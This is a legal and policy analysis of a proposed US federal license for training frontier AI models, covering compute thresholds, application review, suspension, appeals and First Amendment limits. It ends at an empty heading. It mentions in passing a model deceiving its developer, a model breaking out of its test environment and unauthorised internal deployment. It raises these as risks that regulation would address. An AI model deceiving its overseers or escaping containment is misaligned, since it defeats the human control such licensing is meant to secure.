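Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9.2×10^25 operations and then uses another 1.8×10^25 for reinforcement learning. It has 50,000 chips, which peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent utilization throughout. A statute that counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would count 9.2×10^25 operations. The total would be 1.1×10^26 under a statute that also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as SB 53 does according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

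| | Pre-training only | All training |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that counts | 9.2×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 |
| Does the run need a license? | No | Yes |
| When the total passes 10^26 | Never | About day 58, during reinforcement learning |
| If the developer adds reinforcement learning to its plan late | Nothing changes | It must stop before day 58 and apply |

The model is the same in both cases. A rule that counts only pre-training is easier to administer, but it gives companies a reason to move work into reinforcement learning, which is not counted. Counting all training is the better rule for a license, but it means developers must forecast their later training before they start. A company that changes its plans on day 50 may have a finished base model before the agency sees its application. The agency could require developers near the threshold to file their plans in advance.

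### Who needs the license?

When one firm trains a model on another's computers, the firm that decides how to train the model and controls its weights should normally hold the license. The cloud provider could have a narrower duty to check for a license before supplying enough computing power for a covered run. S. 5616 was less clear, because it defined a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. A cloud company that ran the training software for a customer might have fit that definition. If two companies plan a model together and both keep copies of the weights, both should be on the license, since the weights could be stolen from either.

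Universities would rarely need an exemption from a 10^26 threshold, because few can spend $70 million or more on one run. An exemption would also create a loophole, since a company could pay a university to do its training. S. 5616 had no academic exemption in its definitions. Waiving fees and helping with security would support academic research without exempting the most powerful models.

Whether to cover government agencies is harder to decide. A civilian agency should not be able to block a classified military project it is not allowed to examine, but a stolen military model would be as dangerous as a stolen commercial one. Congress could exempt training runs by defense and intelligence agencies from the license but require equivalent security and an internal review. It would have to state whether the exemption includes contractors, because if it did, it could cover most leading developers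 as soon as they had a defense contract.

S. 5616's test of whether US users have access to a model would come too late to decide which training runs abroad need a license, because users get access only after training. A licensing statute could instead apply to anyone training in the United States and to US companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train. If it didn't cover their training abroad, a US developer could avoid the law by renting a data center overseas. For other foreign developers, Congress could set conditions on sales to Americans, which would amount to a release license.

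### Changing the threshold

Thresholds written into law can become outdated quickly. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed, and ordinary computers soon passed the limit. The Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers.

S. 5616 would have kept control with Congress, and the secretary of commerce would have sent it any recommended changes at least every two years. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, developers would need about a sixth as much compute for the same result after two years. California's legislators made a similar choice in SB 53 by removing a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation.

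Congress could make the threshold adjust automatically. Hooker suggests focusing on the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index combining several measures of risk. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer could not know before training how its model would rank against others released that year. Heim and Koessler mention the simpler option of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run. An agency could publish that figure each January, so developers would know it in advance. Either method would gradually exempt models that were no longer at the frontier, even if they remained just as dangerous.

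Delegating the decision to an agency is more flexible, but the usual rulemaking process can take several months to several years. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests letting the agency issue a rule first and take public comments afterward. It also recommends reviews at fixed intervals, citing a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline.

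The delegation would have to be explicit. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that the limit should be 1. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to its reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* ended that deference, so the department would have a weaker case today.

Congress could give the agency limited discretion by starting the threshold at 10^26 operations and letting the agency move it between 10^25 and 10^27. Before each change, the agency would have to publish findings on algorithmic progress, the abilities of models near the threshold and the number of developers affected. The statute could also give it limited power to add a capability test, in case compute stopped being a useful measure. Any change outside those limits would need a new act of Congress.

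## How would applications be decided, enforced and appealed?

No federal agency accepts applications to train AI models, so the procedure has to be drawn from proposals and from permits in other industries. The most detailed proposal is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft. Salvador specifies what a developer would file and what officials would check, but sets no deadline for the agency and provides no appeal, so Congress would have to add both.

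A workable law would make the developer prove before training that it can protect, contain and stop the model. The developer could wait until it wanted to release the finished model to prove that the model is safe. Due process would be a small obstacle to such a law, but slow federal rulemaking would be a larger one, because an agency can take longer to change a rule than a company takes to train a model.

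### What the developer would file

Suppose the company with 50,000 chips wants to train a model with 1.2×10^26 operations over 69 days. Under *Certified Safe*, it would first report how much compute it planned to use and consult informally with a new Federal AI Administration, which Salvador imagines as part of the Energy Department. Plans to use more than 10^26 operations would start the formal process. A project of that size would normally get its own review board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials. The board could accept or reject the company's documents at each later stage.

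The company would then submit a Training Authorization Application with five parts:

- the model's design, its training data and its planned uses
- a timeline giving the number of operations for each stage, including reinforcement learning
- forecasts of the model's test scores at several points during the run, with a range for each
- safety measures, such as how often the company will test the unfinished model
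- the data centers and other places where the company will train or keep the model, and the security at each.

Most of this evidence concerns the company and its plans, since there is no model yet. The exception is the forecasts, which the company would base on earlier models and on how performance tends to improve with compute. The board would probably reject the application if it could not verify the reasoning behind them.

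Salvador argues that developers would have good reason to forecast their models' abilities accurately. A company that overestimated them would have to pay for precautions it didn't need, and one that underestimated them would risk having to pause training partway through. But a company racing a competitor might prefer to start now and risk the pause, especially if the agency had never ordered one.

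### Four permits to borrow from

Existing permit systems differ most in what happens when the agency does nothing.

| Permit | What it allows | If the agency stays silent | How the agency can intervene later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear construction permit, then operating license | Building a reactor, then running it | The company must wait | Order an immediate halt |
| FAA type certificate | Manufacture of a new aircraft design, with further approval of the factory | The manufacturer must wait | Ground the aircraft |
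| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance for a drug trial | Giving an experimental drug to people | The trial may start after 30 days | Impose a "clinical hold" |
| California driverless testing permit | Testing on public roads with nobody at the wheel | The company must wait | Suspend the permit immediately |

Each of these industries has a rule that an AI law could borrow, but none has to deal with a product that thieves can copy in full and that may behave differently during a test.

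### What would the developer have to prove?

Nuclear licensing offers the best model for the approval standard. Under the traditional process, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating license to run it, though it can now apply for both together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can grant the construction permit before the design is complete, if it has reasonable assurance that the company will resolve the remaining safety questions by the end of construction.

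The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1961, in a case about the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Labor unions argued that the government had to find the reactor safe before letting anyone build it. The Court held that a definitive safety finding could wait until the operating license. Justice Douglas dissented, partly because he thought officials would struggle to refuse that license after the company had spent millions of dollars. Fermi 1 got its license, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

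A training license could divide the evidence in the same way. To begin training, the developer would have to give reasonable assurance that it could protect the weights, keep its test machines isolated, and stop the training at any time. It would also need a plan for testing the model, including which results would make it stop training. The developer would submit evidence about the finished model when applying to release it. Douglas's warning applies here too, because an agency would face great pressure to approve the release of a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

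A model may already be good at hacking halfway through its training, whereas a reactor cannot melt down during construction because it contains no fuel. An AI agency would therefore have to deal with some dangers at the first licensing stage that a nuclear regulator can leave for the second.

Belfield would eventually require developers to make a safety case before training, like those for nuclear plants. Such a case could work if the developer based it on containment, but predictions of the model's abilities would be a much weaker basis.

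RAND, a research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If a licensing law passed that year had required protection against the best foreign intelligence services, no company could have obtained a license. Salvador would match the required security to the model's forecast abilities, so an ordinary training run would need less security than one expected to produce an exceptionally capable model.

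The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden on whoever wants the order, unless another statute changes the rule. The developer would therefore have to justify its application, and the agency would have to justify a later suspension. *Certified Safe* also places the burden on the developer, though free speech law might shift some of it to the government if training counts as speech.

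Congress would have to specify the acceptable level of risk separately from the standard of proof. In most administrative hearings, a party has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. If the statute required the developer to prove by that standard that no disaster would happen, the agency might have to license a training run with a 40 percent chance of one. A better statute would require the developer to show, by the same standard, that the chance of a disaster was very low.

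FAA guidance sets the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems at about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that probability from the failure rates of parts, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for an AI model that might deceive its developer. For now, an agency could enforce a list of specific precautions much more easily than a numerical risk limit.

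### How long should the agency have?

Salvador would let the agency delay certification if a developer missed deadlines, but the agency would face no consequence for being slow. The FDA's rule for drug trials is fairer to applicants. To test a new drug on people, a company submits its laboratory and animal data and its plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold because the risks are unreasonable or the data are inadequate.

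A 30-day wait would cost the developer about $65 million, or $2.2 million a day, if its 50,000 chips rented for $1.80 an hour each and sat idle. The actual cost would perhaps be lower, because the company could file while it was still preparing its data and use the chips for other work during the wait.

Automatic approval is more dangerous. Under the drug law of 1938, a manufacturer could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't reject it within 60 days. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey doubted that it was safe. She kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, since each request restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required the FDA's approval before a new drug could go on sale.

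A clinical trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the FDA objects. This rule works because early trials are small. Doctors watch a few dozen people closely, and the FDA can stop the trial after one bad reaction. An AI developer cannot recall a stolen model, so it should need explicit approval from the licensing agency before starting a kind of training run the agency has never reviewed.

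Congress could instead set two deadlines. A run at an approved data center, with the same security as the company's last approved run and no more than twice its compute, could begin after 30 days unless the agency objected. These runs would face a waiting period and a possible veto rather than a true license requirement. The agency would have to decide on any other run within 60 days. If it missed that deadline, the company could ask a court to order a prompt decision, but could not start training. Courts can already compel a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but they tolerate long delays when a statute sets no deadline.

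The statute would also need to prevent the agency from extending its deadline by repeatedly requesting more information, though that tactic was useful in 1960, when Frances Kelsey of the FDA began using it to delay approval of thalidomide. The statute could let the agency stop the clock once for missing information, with a written explanation of what it needed.

### Conditions during the run

A training license would approve a particular plan, including its data centers, security and total compute. *Certified Safe* proposes that the company save copies of the model throughout the run, test them, and compare the scores with its forecasts. For example, the company might forecast that the model will solve 30 to 40 percent of a set of hacking problems by day 23, a third of the way through the run. If the model solved 70 percent, the company would have to revise its later forecasts, and the agency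 could require better security. The agency could also pause the run if it would probably have refused the license based on the new forecasts.

This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty because the agency does not have to be right before training starts, but it depends on useful forecasts. Salvador would accept wide ranges for unusual models, and a company that predicted a score between 10 and 90 percent would almost never be wrong. The agency should ask for narrower ranges as the run proceeds, or name some results that always require a pause.

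While the model was training, the company and the agency would agree on the requirements for its release and the experiments to test whether it meets them. Salvador takes this idea from aircraft certification. The FAA has specific standards, such as requiring emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. It adds "special conditions" for new features, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

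AI regulators have no comparable rulebook. Salvador ranks writing one, and proving that a model meets it, among the deepest problems with the proposal.

Companies can also deceive regulators. Volkswagen put software in 11 million diesel vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators found out in 2015, after an employee told them against supervisors' instructions. Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX, and later concealed what it knew about unsafe systems, according to *Certified Safe*. Two MAX planes crashed, killing 346 people.

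To make cheating harder, Salvador would give officials full access to the trained model and let them secretly choose which experiments to repeat. Officials would still have to confirm that the company was using the same model it had shown them. A company could also deploy a model internally without permission, which Salvador considers another deep problem. Whistleblower protection would therefore matter even if the agency had strong inspection powers.

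### Suspending or revoking a license

California's suspension of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, shows how quickly a regulator can act. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

On October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, effective immediately, but let the company keep its permit to test cars with a safety driver. The department found the driverless cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video, but admitted in 2024 that it had submitted a false report about the crash to federal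 regulators.

An AI law could borrow both the immediate suspension and the separate permits. An agency might forbid a company to let a model use the internet but allow the company to continue research on an isolated machine. However, the Cruise crash happened on a public street, with witnesses and emergency services, while a similar failure in a laboratory might have no outside witness. Even the Cruise suspension came 22 days after the crash, about a third of the time needed for the AI company's training run.

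The Fifth Amendment limits this power by forbidding the federal government to take property without due process, but an applicant may not yet have any property to lose. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a professor had no right to a hearing when a state university did not renew his one-year contract, because he had no legal claim to another year. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) think a court is unlikely to recognize a developer's property interest in a model that does not yet exist, although money already spent on it could help the developer's case. They recommend that the statute specify when a developer becomes entitled to proceed, and that licenses expire unless renewed.

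A company that already has a license is in a stronger position than an applicant. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether he might be liable. In an emergency, however, the hearing can come afterward. The Court ruled in 1908 that Chicago could seize spoiled food from a cold-storage company before holding a hearing.

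To decide how much procedure a company is due, courts balance the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of further procedure on the government. If an unfinished model broke out of its test environment, an agency could almost certainly stop the training run at once and hear the company a few days later. The company could save a copy of the model and resume training if it won. If the company had only filed a report late, the agency should give it notice and time to comply before stopping the run. The Administrative Procedure Act similarly requires notice and a chance to comply before an agency suspends a license, except when the violation is willful or public safety requires otherwise.

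Mark and Scher also warn about equal protection challenges. A company can bring one if officials deliberately treated it differently from similar companies without a rational basis. These challenges would rarely succeed, but an agency that refused one developer and approved its rival should be able to show how the evidence in the two cases differed.

Revoking a license after training has ended would achieve little by itself, because the company would still have the model. The statute would have to let the agency order the company to store the weights securely or, in an extreme case, delete them. Mark and Scher note that restrictions on a model might lead developers to claim compensation for their investment in it.

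### Fines and the right to a jury

The agency would also want to fine companies that trained without a license or broke a license's conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its own judges, because the defendant was entitled to a jury. The licensing agency might therefore have to go to court to fine a developer.

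A Supreme Court decision on June 4, 2026, made enforcement easier. The Court ruled 8–1 against AT&T and Verizon, which had argued that they were entitled to a jury when the Federal Communications Commission fined them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, an agency may find a company liable and set a penalty if the company has to pay only after a new jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the case a "significant sequel" to *Jarkesy*.

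Congress should write the right to a jury trial into the statute. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, the Court relied partly on the fact that communications law expressly gives carriers a jury trial before the government can enforce a penalty. The agency should also state in its order that the company does not have to pay yet. Justice Thomas dissented because the carriers had paid believing in good faith that they had to, and the majority did not decide whether the orders had misled them.

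Congress could let the agency stop a training run immediately while a court considered the fine. *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties, and refusing or suspending a license is a different remedy that agencies have long imposed without juries.

### Appeals

A company that lost before the agency would normally ask it to reconsider and then go to federal court. The court would review whether the agency had followed the statute, considered the evidence and explained its decision, rather than decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

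In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because officials had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. Under that ruling, a rule or decision is "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. An AI agency could lose in court if it refused a company a license for poor security without discussing the company's test results, or while accepting the same safeguards from a competitor.

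Judges defer more to agencies on scientific predictions. In another 1983 case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumptions about the long-term storage of radioactive waste and emphasized its expertise. An AI agency could expect similar deference to its judgments about uncertain dangers only if it explained them well.

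Winning an appeal might not help the company much. A court that finds a flaw usually sends the application back for another decision instead of granting the license, and appeals often take about a year. By then the planned model could be obsolete. Congress could send cases directly to a federal appeals court and require a quick hearing. The judges would need to see confidential security evidence without making it public, because it could help thieves find weaknesses.

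The statute should also specify who can challenge an approval. People who live near a proposed reactor can ask to take part in its licensing, but the risks of an AI model aren't concentrated near any one place. A member of the public worried about a training run would struggle to show the specific injury that federal courts require, so most appeals would probably come from companies. If the agency expected only companies to sue, it might become too willing to approve applications.

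### Can Congress make the agency independent?

Congress usually insulated regulators from politics by creating commissions whose members the president could fire only for misconduct or similar reasons. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump had fired two Democratic commissioners because keeping them did not fit his priorities. He had also removed members of other independent agencies, and those from at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

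The Court reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases internally and files lawsuits. An AI licensing commission would have much the same powers, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will. If Congress protected them from being fired, a court would probably strike down that protection and leave the rest of the agency in place.

The decision left open the status of the Federal Reserve, because of its link to the early national banks, and of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. An AI commission would have no comparable history. Congress might be able to protect members of a technical board from removal if the board only investigated and published findings, since the Court distinguished such work from enforcing the law, but nobody has tested that idea for AI.

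Presidential control increases the danger of favoritism, though it does not make licensing impossible; presidents could already fire the head of the FDA. A president could dismiss officials who refused to license an ally's training run or who insisted on licensing a critic's. Written reasons for decisions would make such favoritism harder to hide. Congress could also require the agency to record any contact with the White House about a particular application, and a company could use those records in court.

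### Rules that take longer than training

The agency would need general rules before deciding many applications. For a significant rule, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs can take up to 90 days to review the proposal. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take up to another 90 days to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps could take 240 days, more than three times as long as the company's 69-day training run. The agency would also need time to write the rule and respond to comments.

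AI changes quickly enough for the length of a rulemaking to matter. METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizons of AI models on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had reached about 27 hours. The table shows how much that figure would grow during different rulemakings if the trend continued.

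| Schedule | Days | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day comment period only | 30 | 1.2 times |
| Two White House reviews and 60 days for comments | 240 | 4.6 times |
| The same reviews and 180 days for comments | 360 | 9.8 times |
| The 240-day schedule plus six months of drafting | About 423 | 14 times |

After 240 days, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 123 hours, or roughly three working weeks. If an agency proposed special rules for models that could do 40-hour tasks, the leading models would pass that level in about two months, while the White House was still reviewing the proposal.

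Time horizons do not measure danger directly, and the trend could slow. Many good rules would not need updating. A requirement to isolate test machines makes as much sense for a model with a 123-hour horizon as for one with a 27-hour horizon. Delays in updating would be worst for rules that named particular tests, abilities or levels of compute.

Other laws can add to the delay. A major rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it. The Paperwork Reduction Act may also require White House approval before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions, and a requirement in a general rule is treated as meeting that threshold even if it affects fewer companies. Mark and Scher estimate that this approval process takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, including the final 60-day review. Some of this can happen while the agency is working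 on the rule.

### How Congress could speed things up

Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI licensing from the public comment process, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. Congress can waive all three, but a complete exemption would be a mistake. Commenters could point out that a test does not work or that a rule covers harmless models, and an agency that never heard those objections would be more likely to lose in court.

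An exemption from White House review might also have little effect after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president who can fire the agency's head can insist on seeing a rule before the agency issues it. A statutory deadline would be harder to evade. If Congress required an updated rule within 60 days, there would be no time for two 90-day reviews.

The existing exceptions to the comment requirement are less reliable. An agency can skip comments for "good cause", or when a rule concerns military or foreign affairs. A federal appeals court accepted good cause for rules adopted in 2003 to keep people who posed a security threat from holding pilot certificates. But courts interpret the good cause exception narrowly, and a district court blocked the federal mask requirement for public transportation partly because the government had misused the exception. An AI agency that relied on good cause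 for every update would risk having a court block those updates.

Interim rules are a better solution. Congress could let the agency put an urgent rule into effect immediately, take comments for 60 days, and then confirm or change it. The rule would expire after a year if the agency had done neither. Export officials used a similar procedure for their November 2026 rule on overseas data centers.

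The agency could also leave the details that change fastest out of its rules and put them in guidance. The FAA publishes "advisory circulars" that suggest ways to show compliance, and an AI agency could update similar guidance without a comment period. Guidance is not binding, so a developer could propose another test. The agency could impose a binding requirement for an unusual model through that developer's license. It would have to explain the condition and treat similar applicants alike, but would not have to write a rule for the whole industry first.

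Congress would need to write the basic requirements into the statute, including the compute threshold, the first set of security conditions and the deadlines for deciding applications. Otherwise the law might prohibit unlicensed training from the day it took effect, while the agency spent a year or more deciding how anyone could get a license.

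## Would the First Amendment allow a training license?

The First Amendment would probably allow a training license that depends on how much compute a developer uses and how well the developer protects the model. A court would be more likely to strike down a licensing law if officials judged the model's output, and more likely still if the law banned publishing the model's weights. No court has ruled on a license to train an AI model, so these predictions rest on cases about computer code, film censorship and permits for rallies.

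The First Amendment bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. A license to speak is a prior restraint, because the speaker must stay silent until an official grants permission. Whether a license to train is also a prior restraint depends on several questions, some much more settled than others.

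| Question | Likely answer | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Is training speech? | Mostly conduct, with an expressive side | No court has decided |
| Does the First Amendment cover source code? | Yes, when people use it to communicate | Fairly settled, except for purely functional code |
| Does it cover model weights? | Probably not in ordinary use | Open |
| Does it cover a model's outputs? | Probably, at least through the rights of users | Open |
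| How strictly will a court review the law? | More strictly if the law is aimed at content | The tests are settled, but not how they apply to AI |
| Which procedural safeguards must the law have? | More if officials judge content | Fairly settled for films and permits |

### The encryption cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export license for both. Posting the code online counted as exporting it because foreigners could download it. The department dropped the license requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

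The Commerce Department later took over the licensing. Its rules generally let people export encryption code printed in a book without a license, but not the same code on a floppy disk. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. The applicant could not appeal to a court.

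In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. The court therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, and that they were unconstitutional because they gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

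No judge, in California or elsewhere, has to follow that 1999 ruling, though lawyers still cite its reasoning. The Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with more judges, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion that September. The government then loosened its rules, so the rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but the trial judge decided in 2003 that he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

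*Junger v. Daley* (2000) does bind federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court sent the case back for a judge to weigh the government's interest in what the code could do, and did not strike down the rules.

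A court can accept that code is speech and still uphold a law restricting it, as the Second Circuit did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that both source code and object code, the version a computer runs, can be speech when one programmer sends it to another. It upheld the ban anyway, because Congress had prohibited the program for what it did to DVDs and not for any idea it expressed.

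### Code that only performs a function

In February 2026 the Third Circuit narrowed the idea that code is speech. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

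Krause rejected the comparison with music because a score cannot carry out a task on its own. An act is not speech just because it teaches someone how to do it. Under the court's test, a judge must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain these things in its complaint, and the court never decided whether the gun files were speech.

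In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The justices asked New Jersey to respond, and the state filed its opposition on November 25 (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). If the Court takes the case, its decision could also answer much of the same question about model weights.

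### Is training a model speech?

A government lawyer would describe a training run as an industrial process in which chips adjust numbers for weeks and nobody reads the result. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The Court saw no First Amendment issue because the law targeted conduct that expressed nothing. On this view, a training license would not be a speech rule, just as a fire code is not one when applied to a newspaper's offices.

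The best contrary argument is that the developer acts as an editor. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, wrote in Lawfare in 2024 that AI companies guide what their programs say by selecting training data, writing algorithms and fine-tuning the models. He thinks this gives them a claim to the same rights as publishers who set a newspaper's editorial direction. The Supreme Court offered some support that year in *Moody v. NetChoice*, when it treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. However, Justice Barrett questioned in a concurring opinion whether those choices would still be expression if a company handed them to an AI system.

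History also supports the developers' argument. England required licenses for printed works until 1695 and limited the number of master printers, and the framers of the First Amendment wanted to prevent that kind of control. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The first $100,000 worth each year was exempt, so only a few large papers paid. A developer could compare compute to ink, and the 10^26 threshold to the $100,000 exemption.

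This is a serious argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, Minnesota had singled out the press and could not explain why, whereas Congress could explain that only the largest models pose certain dangers. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court accepted that a special characteristic of a medium can justify special rules for it. Second, a compute threshold would also cover models of proteins or the weather, so it looks less like a rule about speech and would be easier to defend than a licensing law written only for chatbots.

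### Algorithms and weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them to students. Mark and Scher expect weights to get no protection, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and the numbers instruct a machine.

They rely partly on *Bernstein* for this, but they misread the Ninth Circuit as refusing to protect object code. The panel expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of expressive uses, as Krause notes, and *Corley* later accepted that object code can be speech.

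Their conclusion about weights doesn't depend on *Bernstein*, though. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against First Amendment protection for weights.

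An open-weight developer has a good reply, because researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and developers often publish them for that purpose. Under the Third Circuit's test, sending weights to a researcher might be expressive even if copying the same file to a company's server is not. That argument would help a developer challenge a ban on publishing much more than a training license, since no weights exist before training.

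A training license also leaves the developer free to publish its algorithms. Mark and Scher expect a law that made AI research secret to be much harder to defend under the First Amendment, because it would stop scientists from sharing their findings with each other.

### Are a model's outputs speech?

The status of outputs matters because a developer may argue that stopping a training run silences everything the model would have said.

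In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that nobody is communicating when a model produces an answer, because the model has no constitutional rights, the developer doesn't choose the words, and the user only asks the question. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) rely more on intention. They argue that a model has none, so its outputs are not speech and users have no right to receive them.

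TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to question whether words strung together are speech, and adds, "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful." A federal judge in Florida had raised that question in 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's outputs as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question.

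Mark and Scher take a middle position that seems more likely to win. They doubt that courts will give a model rights of its own, but they expect courts to protect people who use one to write or to learn. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether the foreign authors had rights. Atkinson and colleagues could answer that those authors, unlike a model, were human and meant what they wrote.

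The newest case leaves the question open. A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 bans AI "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that the ban restricts free speech, while the state called it narrowly tailored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). In September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had delayed suing and failed to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed.

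Even if Salib is right, the First Amendment would still limit a licensing agency. Salib accepts that weaker protection applies when the government regulates listening or tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. In *Saia v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule requiring the police chief's permission to use a loudspeaker, because the rule gave the chief no standards to follow. An AI license that officials could refuse for any reason would have the same defect.

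### How strictly would a court review the law?

A law that does not affect speech needs only a rational basis, which is easy to show. If a law does affect speech, courts next ask whether it depends on the content of the speech.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, which applies whatever the speaker's subject or opinion. The government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law, which treats speech differently because of what it communicates. The government must then have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. According to AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, laws regulating a chatbot's message would face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

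*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is a useful precedent for the government. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, because Congress could reasonably want to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. A court could treat a training license the same way, without deciding whether training is speech.

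### What the licensing cases require

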